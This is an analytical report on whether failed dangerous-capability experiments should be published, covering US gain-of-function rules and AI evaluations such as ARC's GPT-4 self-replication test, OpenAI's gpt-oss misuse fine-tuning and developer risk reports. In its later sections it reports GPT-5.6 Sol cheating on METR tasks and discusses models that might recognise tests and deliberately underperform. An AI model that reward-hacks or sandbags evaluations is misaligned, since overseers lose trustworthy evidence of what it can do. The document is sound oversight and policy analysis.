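Restricted sharing is as difficult for failures as for successes. In 2012 officials would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could see the details, keep those scientists from passing them on, and find a way around export controls and freedom-of-information law. Countries with outbreaks had a good claim to the information because they had supplied many of the samples. The same was true in 2006, when health institutes in Vietnam and Indonesia were among those that provided viruses and materials for the CDC study. Such a system would be even harder to justify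 for a failed experiment, which leaves less to protect.

On these arguments, the CDC was right to publish in 2006, and would have been even if its paper had done little good, because the paper gave an attacker so little help. The case for publishing the *Virology* paper is less clear. Publishing failures but delaying successes also has a drawback, because a laboratory that reports its failures and then stops publishing may reveal that it has succeeded.

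### Intention, expectation and outcome

American rules on gain-of-function research mainly control what the government funds, and mostly leave publication decisions to scientists and journals. They affect what can be published about failures because they determine which experiments take place and whom researchers must tell about them. A rule can apply because of what the researchers want to produce, what experts expect the work to produce, or what it does produce. A failed experiment may fall under a rule of either of the first two kinds.

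The earliest rules after the H5N1 dispute applied to research based on its expected results. Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) describes a framework for deciding whether to fund proposals "anticipated to generate" bird flu viruses that spread between mammals through the air. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for a wider group of projects, those that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more able to spread through the air, in mammals.

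NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, then discussed experimental details and results with the scientists in charge to decide which ones it did cover. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, told Scientific American that it was hard to say how much deliberate mutation would meet the standard, since viruses mutate anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the pause as depending on the intent of the research. On that reading, the pause would not have covered a study that was meant to weaken a virus but had a fair chance of strengthening it.

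The government expected to finish its review in under a year, but the pause lasted more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it that December, when a new framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it. The framework applied to proposals for research that experts could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

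The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) added actual outcomes to the criteria for oversight. It covered research on listed pathogens that was reasonably anticipated to have a dangerous result "or does result" in one, so an unexpected success also counted. Scientists who found during an experiment that it might fall under the policy had to stop and report it. The policy defined "reasonably anticipated" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, which excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely.

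That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It called for a replacement policy within 120 days and required agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The suspension covered work that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine.

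The replacement took 441 days. On 20 July 2026, the White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such an outcome can still receive funding if an independent board reviews it first and it has a plan to ensure the outcome does not occur.

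The table shows how the wording of each rule applies to four kinds of experiment, assuming that the experiment involves a pathogen the rule covers and that the possible harm is serious enough to meet the rule's threshold.

| Rule | Sought and plausible, but failed | Sought against very long odds, and failed | Not sought, but a substantial risk that never materialised | Neither sought nor expected, but happened |
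|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 2017 framework | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 2024 policy | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2025 order | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2026 policy | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

All five rules would probably have covered the CDC's 2006 experiment. Two earlier pandemics had come from mixed viruses, so experts would have seen a real chance that the hybrids would spread. The experiment's failure would not have exempted it, because reviewers would have decided before it began.

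The 2025 order is the least certain. The CDC could have argued that it only wanted to learn whether a hybrid would spread, not to make one that did. A critic could answer that the team deliberately made the hybrids and tested them for that property. The 2026 policy makes this argument less important, because an experiment with a substantial risk of success counts whatever the researchers wanted.

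The *Virology* study would count as a success under the 2026 wording if it met the condition about serious harm to society. The listed outcomes include any increase in a pathogen's ability to spread, and the group's altered viruses spread where the original had not.

### How the rules affect the reporting of failures

When a review rule depends on what experts expect an experiment to produce, published failures can change how the rule applies to the next proposal. Suppose experts give an experiment a 20% chance of making a virus spread. Three groups then try related experiments and fail. If such spread was possible, each attempt had a 50% chance of revealing it. Assuming the attempts were independent, the experts' estimate should fall to about 3%. They may eventually decide that success is highly unlikely, and the next experiment will escape review.

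That is reasonable if the experiments were done properly. If all three groups made the same mistake, the estimate is too low and the fourth group may succeed without anyone having checked its precautions. But if the groups had not reported their failures, reviewers would have kept spending time on experiments that were very unlikely to work. Reviewers need to know enough about each failure to judge why it happened, though they could get that information in confidence.

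A rule that depends on intention is less sensitive to past failures, because it covers a group that is still trying however often others have failed. But it may discourage people from reporting their own failures. A scientist on a federal grant who publishes an unsuccessful attempt to make a virus more contagious also publishes evidence of seeking a prohibited outcome. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher or institution that commits a violation can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The scientist might therefore describe the experiment's aim differently or not publish the result.

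The duty to report is also easier to apply to successes. Under the 2026 policy, scientists who find that their work may meet the definition must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An unexpected success is an obvious time to do so. An experiment meant to produce a prohibited outcome met the definition from the start, so its failure gives them nothing new to report.

Even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about vague wording, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy does not define "seeks" or "substantial risk". It is also unclear how much weight reviewers should give to what a failed experiment might teach others. The policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, so an agency could decide that a study was too dangerous because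 of what readers would learn from it.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the prohibited categories are too broad and that stopping the research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM officer argues for spending on safer laboratories and training instead. The funding ban does not cover privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal money must report such work each year. It also generally exempts research done entirely on computers, so it would normally not apply to a failed attempt to design a more dangerous virus that way.

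The 2026 policy does not forbid publication. Its official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, states that the government does not intend to impede publication. The policy encourages journals to consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, and researchers may have to warn a publisher before submitting one. These provisions depend on the type of research, not its results, so a failure could receive the same scrutiny as a success.

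As of late 2026, agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and the suspension ordered in 2025 continues until that guidance and the review system are in place. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, projects the agency had identified as potentially dangerous were still paused in September. The new review board will have to publish its recommendations on proposals every year, leaving out sensitive details. It does not have to publish the experiments' results, so outsiders may learn that an experiment went ahead but not that it failed.

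## AI failures that a stronger model can reverse

Failures in AI are often less durable than failures in biology or computer security, because the attempt may have lacked only a better model. Anyone who kept the prompts, tools and training data can run the same attempt on next year's model, and it may work. By contrast, if the CDC remade its 2006 hybrid viruses, they would presumably still not spread between ferrets, and a patched computer will go on resisting an attack that relied on the patched flaw.

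Rerunning an AI test takes less time than repeating an experiment in biology. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a new model on the group's software tasks takes about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but breakdowns and checks usually extend the work to at least a week or two. The laboratory trial of AI help for beginners took more than a year.

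Materials from a failed attempt can be harmless when published and useful to an attacker two years later. This risk is easy to exaggerate, though. METR chooses the software around each new model afresh, after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. An attacker with a strong new model may likewise have little use for a program written in 2023 to make up for the weaknesses of a 2023 model.

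A list of failed methods also goes out of date. In the earlier example of ten routes, a route that failed a perfectly reliable test was ruled out for good, but an AI method that fails such a test can still work when the next model comes out.

### The GPT-4 autonomy test

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could replicate autonomously by getting money, renting servers and setting up new copies of itself. The testers put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model as "ineffective" at autonomous replication.

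The system card called the experiments preliminary and noted that ARC had not given the model extra training for the task. ARC would have to do that, and test the final version, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

In the best-known part of the account, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone, so the anecdote made the model look more independent than it was. With more work, though, the model might have done better than the negative result suggested.

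The description of the test inspired Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, an open-source program that has a language model work towards a goal in steps. *Potential risks of publication and our response* (ARC Evals, 2023) reports that Richards confirmed this in a written exchange with the testers. Such direct evidence for the roadmap argument is rare, and ARC Evals had no obvious reason to invent something so awkward for its own work.

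Richards apparently got the idea of letting a model act in a loop from the system card. He did not need a list of failed approaches, and the idea would have been just as clear if the test had succeeded. The case is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even though the card gave only the outcome and a rough description of the method. Richards was building a general tool, so the case doesn't show that the description helped anyone who meant harm.

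ARC Evals thinks a project like Auto-GPT would probably have emerged soon anyway. It points to LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, whose developers worked independently and started before ARC Evals had published anything. LangChain is evidence that others had similar ideas, but it doesn't show how much later a program like Auto-GPT would have appeared. ARC Evals accepts that there is a real risk of speeding up work on agents.

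### What ARC Evals withheld

Later in 2023 the team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They tested four simple agents, each a language model with tools for acting on a computer, on 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. None completed "Set up GPT-J", which required installing a freely available language model on a rented server. The study warned that these failures could not rule out that agents would succeed in the near future.

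Before publishing this study, ARC Evals removed the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and the more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Safety researchers could ask to see more, and the team planned to share some of the material with AI laboratories and policymakers.

ARC Evals made these cuts even though its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk overall and do little to advance dangerous capabilities. Staff opinions varied. The team also guessed that most stakeholders would have approved of fuller publication. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, there had been little public debate, and the analysis was at an early stage, so the team chose to be cautious for the time being.

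ARC Evals' initial decision to withhold the transcripts is defensible because a team can publish transcripts later but can't take them back. ARC Evals eventually published them, and a later version of the study links to them. But waiting can make a transcript less useful for judging how close agents are to success, because it is most useful for that while the model in it is still among the strongest.

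The cuts probably did little to stop others from building similar agents. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an outsider who wrote one based on GPT-4 that could run commands and use a web browser. The agent ran on a laptop and had none of the accounts or payment details that the original agents could use, so the experiment was not an exact copy. Still, the attempt suggests that the published description was enough to start from. The missing transcripts would have been more useful to a reader who wanted to know why the agents had failed.

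### Christiano's case for sharing

ARC Evals referred readers to Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) for the argument in favor of fuller publication. Christiano, who had supported the team from its beginnings and co-authored its study, wrote the essay at the team's request but spoke only for himself. He argued that researchers should publish their tests, the results, frank discussion of what agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results.

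Christiano's main reason is that underestimating AI is more dangerous than speeding it up. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on guarding it. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities only when they know about them. Even a cautious developer can fail if, for instance, it assumes its model can't tell a test from real use. He thought that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

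Christiano also argued that information about capabilities mostly informs people outside the field, because the researchers driving progress use the models every day and already know roughly what they can do. He was thinking of policymakers, but outsiders also include attackers.

Christiano accepted that publication would make some progress happen sooner, but thought that slower progress later would partly offset this. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he suggested, perhaps only millions on agents. He expected early work on agents to use up easy improvements that others would otherwise have made later, with much more money. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

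He also valued a later day about twice as much as a day now, because researchers would then have more powerful systems to study. On those figures, the half day returned is worth a full day today, so the acceleration causes no net loss. If only 0.2 of a day came back, the net loss would be 0.6 of a day, and if 0.9 came back, the net gain would be 0.8.

He also thought agents seemed unusually safe for a form of AI, because they work through steps that people can read and would probably approve. He wrote that agents might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking, which is getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task.

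Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI progress, though he called the figure a "wild guess". It covers AI in general and does not depend on the special advantages he saw in agents. But he was writing mainly about the risk that AI systems take control from people. He did not estimate how much a published test might help someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network, which is the main harm to consider for many failed attempts at dangerous capabilities.

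### How the argument has aged

The GPT-J task shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) recorded no successes in 100 trials on replication tasks, one of which involved loading an open-source language model, though GPT-4o completed some of the steps. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) reported systems that had copied themselves onto another machine and started the copy without help. This experiment differed from METR's and did not require a system to earn money or avoid being shut down, but it included the kind of work that every agent had failed at in 2023.

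METR now summarises agents' progress by their time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model takes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

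METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for METR's original trend. At that pace, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 10 hours by November 2026. A working week is roughly four times as long, so even someone who had extended METR's trend would have expected too little.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she recalls predicting a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached an estimated 12 hours, two and a half months after its predecessor was released. Her experience supports Christiano's claim that people underestimate AI, but it also suggests that publication would only partly correct this, since few people had better information than METR's researchers.

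Agents have improved much less at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A newer model is therefore more likely to reverse a failure at a task with a clear test of success, such as getting into a practice network, than a failure of judgement.

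Recent evidence gives less support to the idea that later delays will make up for acceleration now. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

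If agents help to build their successors, a day gained early can lead to further gains later instead of a slowdown. Christiano allowed for this in a footnote, saying that the time given back could be negative. Suppose bringing progress forward by one day now loses another half day later. If later days are worth double, the total loss equals two of today's days. METR's findings don't settle whether early gains lead to further gains or a slowdown, because nobody can observe how fast agents would have improved without the early work.

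Outsiders can't fully check those findings either. In 2026 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could "accelerate other AI developers", though METR was free to disclose the removal. In 2023 the evaluators had removed material from their own study out of concern about dangerous capabilities. Either concern for safety or concern about competitors could have led to Anthropic's cuts.

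Christiano's hope about reward hacking has held up least well. In June 2026 METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Serious reward hacking has therefore appeared while agents are still worse than people at much ordinary work.

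A likely explanation is that developers did not improve agents in the way Christiano considered safe, which was to build agents that take steps a person would approve of. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics came instead from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result. In his essay, Christiano treats training towards measurable goals as the source of the danger. The cheating undermines the specific argument for sharing information about agents, but not his broader argument about underestimation.

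That broader argument supports publishing the details of failed attempts more than publishing their outcomes. A reader who learns only that GPT-4 was "ineffective" may underestimate its successors, which is the mistake Christiano wanted to prevent. A transcript that shows an agent finishing nine steps out of ten is a much better warning. Attackers could also read the transcript, a risk that Christiano did not include in his estimate.

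### How long a failure lasts

Time horizons give a rough estimate of when models will succeed at a task they now fail. If a model's horizon is H and the failed task takes a human expert T, the horizon has to double log₂(T/H) times before a model should succeed half the time. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025.

| Time the task takes a human expert | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
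|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 13 months | 7 months |
| 40 hours | 29 months | 15 months |
| 160 hours | 43 months | 22 months |

Someone who read in August 2025 that a model had failed at a 40-hour task might reasonably have relied on that result until early 2028. At the faster pace of progress, it was out of date by late 2026. An attacker who can retry unnoticed will not have to wait for a model that succeeds 50% of the time.

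The estimate is crude. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The method also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are well specified and which a computer can usually score. It does not cover a biology project that fails because nobody on the team can keep cells alive.

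A report of an AI failure stays useful longer if someone repeats the test when a stronger model appears. Publishing the test materials would let anyone do this, including attackers. If the developer keeps them private, everyone else has to rely on the developer to report when the old result no longer holds.

### OpenAI's misuse test of its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Before the release, the company tried to make the larger one dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the attempt in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker who was skilled at training models and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as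 capable as possible in biology and, separately, in computer attacks.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared their altered models with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

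The computer-attack version scored below o3 throughout. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the practice networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. They thought that many tries might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching code in private, but would deter one who had to stay hidden on a live system.

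OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the High capability threshold. This result contributed to the decision to release the model. The claim of inability had more effort behind it than most, because the testers used OpenAI's best training methods instead of only writing prompts. They still listed reasons they might have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools.

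OpenAI published the scores, the general method and an account of what the models got wrong, but kept back the altered models and the details of their training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the little help the general description would give attackers. The decision fits the view of Song and colleagues in the Singapore Consensus that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, may be sensitive to share. Withholding the altered models was right. The attempt had failed to reach the threshold, but the training had substantially improved the model on many biology tests, and anyone with a copy would have gained that improvement without doing the training.

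Parts of the conclusion are out of date. The models compared were all from mid-2025, and o3 was a low standard even then, because OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. The study also described the best models of the time as well below expert human attackers. Since then, AI has helped researchers develop the PHP attacks and find new weaknesses in encryption schemes.

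In the study, the model's computer attacks failed mostly because it managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. These problems have little to do with security, so a later open model that is better at long tasks could overcome them without any special training in hacking. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High capability.

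Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models. This finding matters less for gpt-oss itself once stronger open models are available. But comparing each new model only with the best one already out can miss a gradual increase in danger. If each release were 5% more capable than the last, fifteen releases would roughly double capability. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the change.

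OpenAI can retest and restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded. The weights in those copies are fixed, but the tools and training methods that people can apply to them will improve. Repeating the misuse test every year with the best methods available would show whether the 2025 result still holds. If it didn't, OpenAI could warn people to strengthen their other defences.

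## What AI developers report when a dangerous capability is not found

OpenAI decided for itself how much to publish about its attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, and other AI developers have mostly been free to do the same. When a company's testers fail to bring out a dangerous capability, the company typically publishes some scores and a statement that the model is below its threshold of concern. Industry guidance, the company's own policy and, increasingly, the law determine how much more it discloses.

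### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum based its three tiers for biology tests on discussions with experts and among its member companies. It advises developers to share information more widely only when they are confident that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard.

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, who took part, which models the developer tested, an example task, the main results and the study's limitations, including its statistical power. Developers should report results on public benchmarks in full.
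- **Trusted networks:** detailed methods, full descriptions of the attacks the developer is worried about, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques used to get more out of the model. The networks include government agencies, vetted researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets. A developer may share a weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months.

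Suppose a company runs a small trial and finds that its model doesn't help students plan a virology experiment. The public would learn what kind of trial it was, how small it was, who took part and how they did. Only trusted contacts would learn exactly what the students had to do and how the company had prepared the model, and without those details no one could tell if the test was weak.

Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but too few agreed, so the Forum put these methods in the middle tier. It suggests that developers could still publish how many hours they spent, or general principles such as letting the model use tools. A reader could tell from the hours whether the testers spent an afternoon or three months, but not whether they used the time well.

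The Forum also reports that some experts want developers to be more transparent about everything when they make an inability claim. If tests indicate that a model lacks a capability, a detailed account of the tests should contain little that would help an attacker. Outsiders also need the detail to check the claim. These two reasons conflict, because outsiders need to check the claim only if it might be wrong, and if it is wrong, the account may describe a capability the model has.

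The experts' conclusion can still be right. Suppose a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability has a 10% chance of being false. Leaving aside what attackers might learn about other models, a detailed account can help them only in that 10% of cases, when it also gives outsiders a chance to catch the mistake. When a developer has confirmed a dangerous capability, the details are certainly hazardous and there is no false reassurance to correct.

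This argument assumes that outsiders can act on what they read, but often they couldn't repeat a test even with full instructions. Developers may test a model without its safeguards, while outsiders can use only the protected version. In such cases, giving a few independent testers access to the unprotected model would do more good than publishing the method, and carry less risk.

The Forum lets the tier depend on the test result for eight of the eighteen kinds of information on its list. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall level of risk. Withholding hazardous details is sensible, but this rule lets a developer decide what to reveal after seeing the results. Developers could limit the temptation to pick flattering details by choosing a reporting format before the test, much as researchers registered the main measure of the mid-2025 laboratory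 trial in advance.

### What company policies promise

The Forum's tiers are only recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, goes further in one respect by committing the company to publish negative results. Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report that gives its test results for each model covered and discusses whether the company thinks any of them has crossed a threshold.

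Under Section 3.5 of the policy, Anthropic may remove material for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and will try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it too, but they now get a minimally redacted version.

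The rules on outside review are weaker for negative results. Anthropic must get a full external review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic itself believes has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions are so important that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. If Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed that threshold, it can redact heavily without triggering the requirement. If that conclusion is mistaken, the review most likely to expose the mistake is therefore not required.

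External review is a partial remedy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of any report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR access to private versions of some sections.

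When an external review takes place, the policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They must also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction is relevant to a disagreement with the company.

The policy covers unreleased models less fully than released ones. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of a model it uses only internally if the model could pose much greater risks than earlier ones through automated research or through misalignment, which means pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Greater ability in biology alone does not trigger this duty. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. The pause made this gap in the policy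 more important, because a company can still learn a great deal from testing a model it does not release.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promises to publish results for major releases, including the scope of the testing, the findings in each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI may redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The company brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

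Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. The framework contains no similar promise to publish a finding that a model is below that level, but the company does publish such findings in model cards and separate safety reports.

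| Policy | Is there a promise to publish negative results? | Detail promised | Grounds for redaction | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, every 3–6 months | Test results for each model covered, and the reasoning about risk | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and other reasons; the company discloses each redaction | Required only for a heavily redacted report on a model past the AI research threshold, or if the Trust asks |
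| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, for major releases | Scope of testing, results by category, reasons for release | Safety, intellectual property and similar needs | When the company thinks it is warranted and feasible |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | None for negative results | Confidentiality limits what it shares with governments | No general requirement |

In each case the company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold and makes the first decision about what to redact. This is a conflict of interest, because a company that wants to release a model benefits from a negative result and from hiding weaknesses in the evidence. The companies also know most about what an attacker could learn from the details, which is a good reason to involve them in redaction but not to leave it entirely to them.

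### A public "not yet"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how redaction can change the meaning of a negative result. The report, published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of the capabilities it assessed was speeding up AI research, which could bring on other dangers before governments and companies are prepared for them.

In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR could reveal about the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

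Suppose, for illustration, that the best estimate is 1.97, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but readers could not tell from "not yet" that the estimate was close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

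METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning threshold below the point of serious danger. But the warning is useful only if people hear it in time, and METR published its review almost three months after Anthropic's report.

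Anthropic could redact METR's review as well, but METR had the right to disclose whether any redactions affected its findings. This kind of statement takes little effort and is valuable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Reviewers have worked under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the text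 before METR signed off on it.

That assessment also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. An outside check of this kind can expose bad reasoning and unjustified conclusions, but it is less likely to reveal that the company ran its own tests poorly.

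Reviewers have nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. However, METR (2025) judged that the redactions in a pilot report on sabotage by AI models were justified on balance.

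The August report also claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning about a plan without writing any of it down. Much of its argument that misalignment poses little risk relies on this claim. According to Mowshowitz, the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. This source of false negatives is peculiar to AI, since a virus cannot deliberately fail a test. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

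### Do the reports support their conclusions?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies the safety practices of AI companies, criticized how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justify their safety claims. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that the companies often published strong scores in biology and computer security, then declared the model below the danger level without explaining why the scores supported that conclusion.

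His examples came from models released that spring. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that the model was close to its High threshold but had not crossed it. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic gave numerical thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities, and that outsiders had too little information to tell by how much.

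The STREAM standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published two months later, addresses much of this. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and supplied a three-page template. Developers who follow it describe how they elicited the model's abilities, which safeguards were active and how people did on the same test. They also state what result would have changed their conclusion. A reader can then see whether a score of 60% was far below the threshold for concern or just under it.

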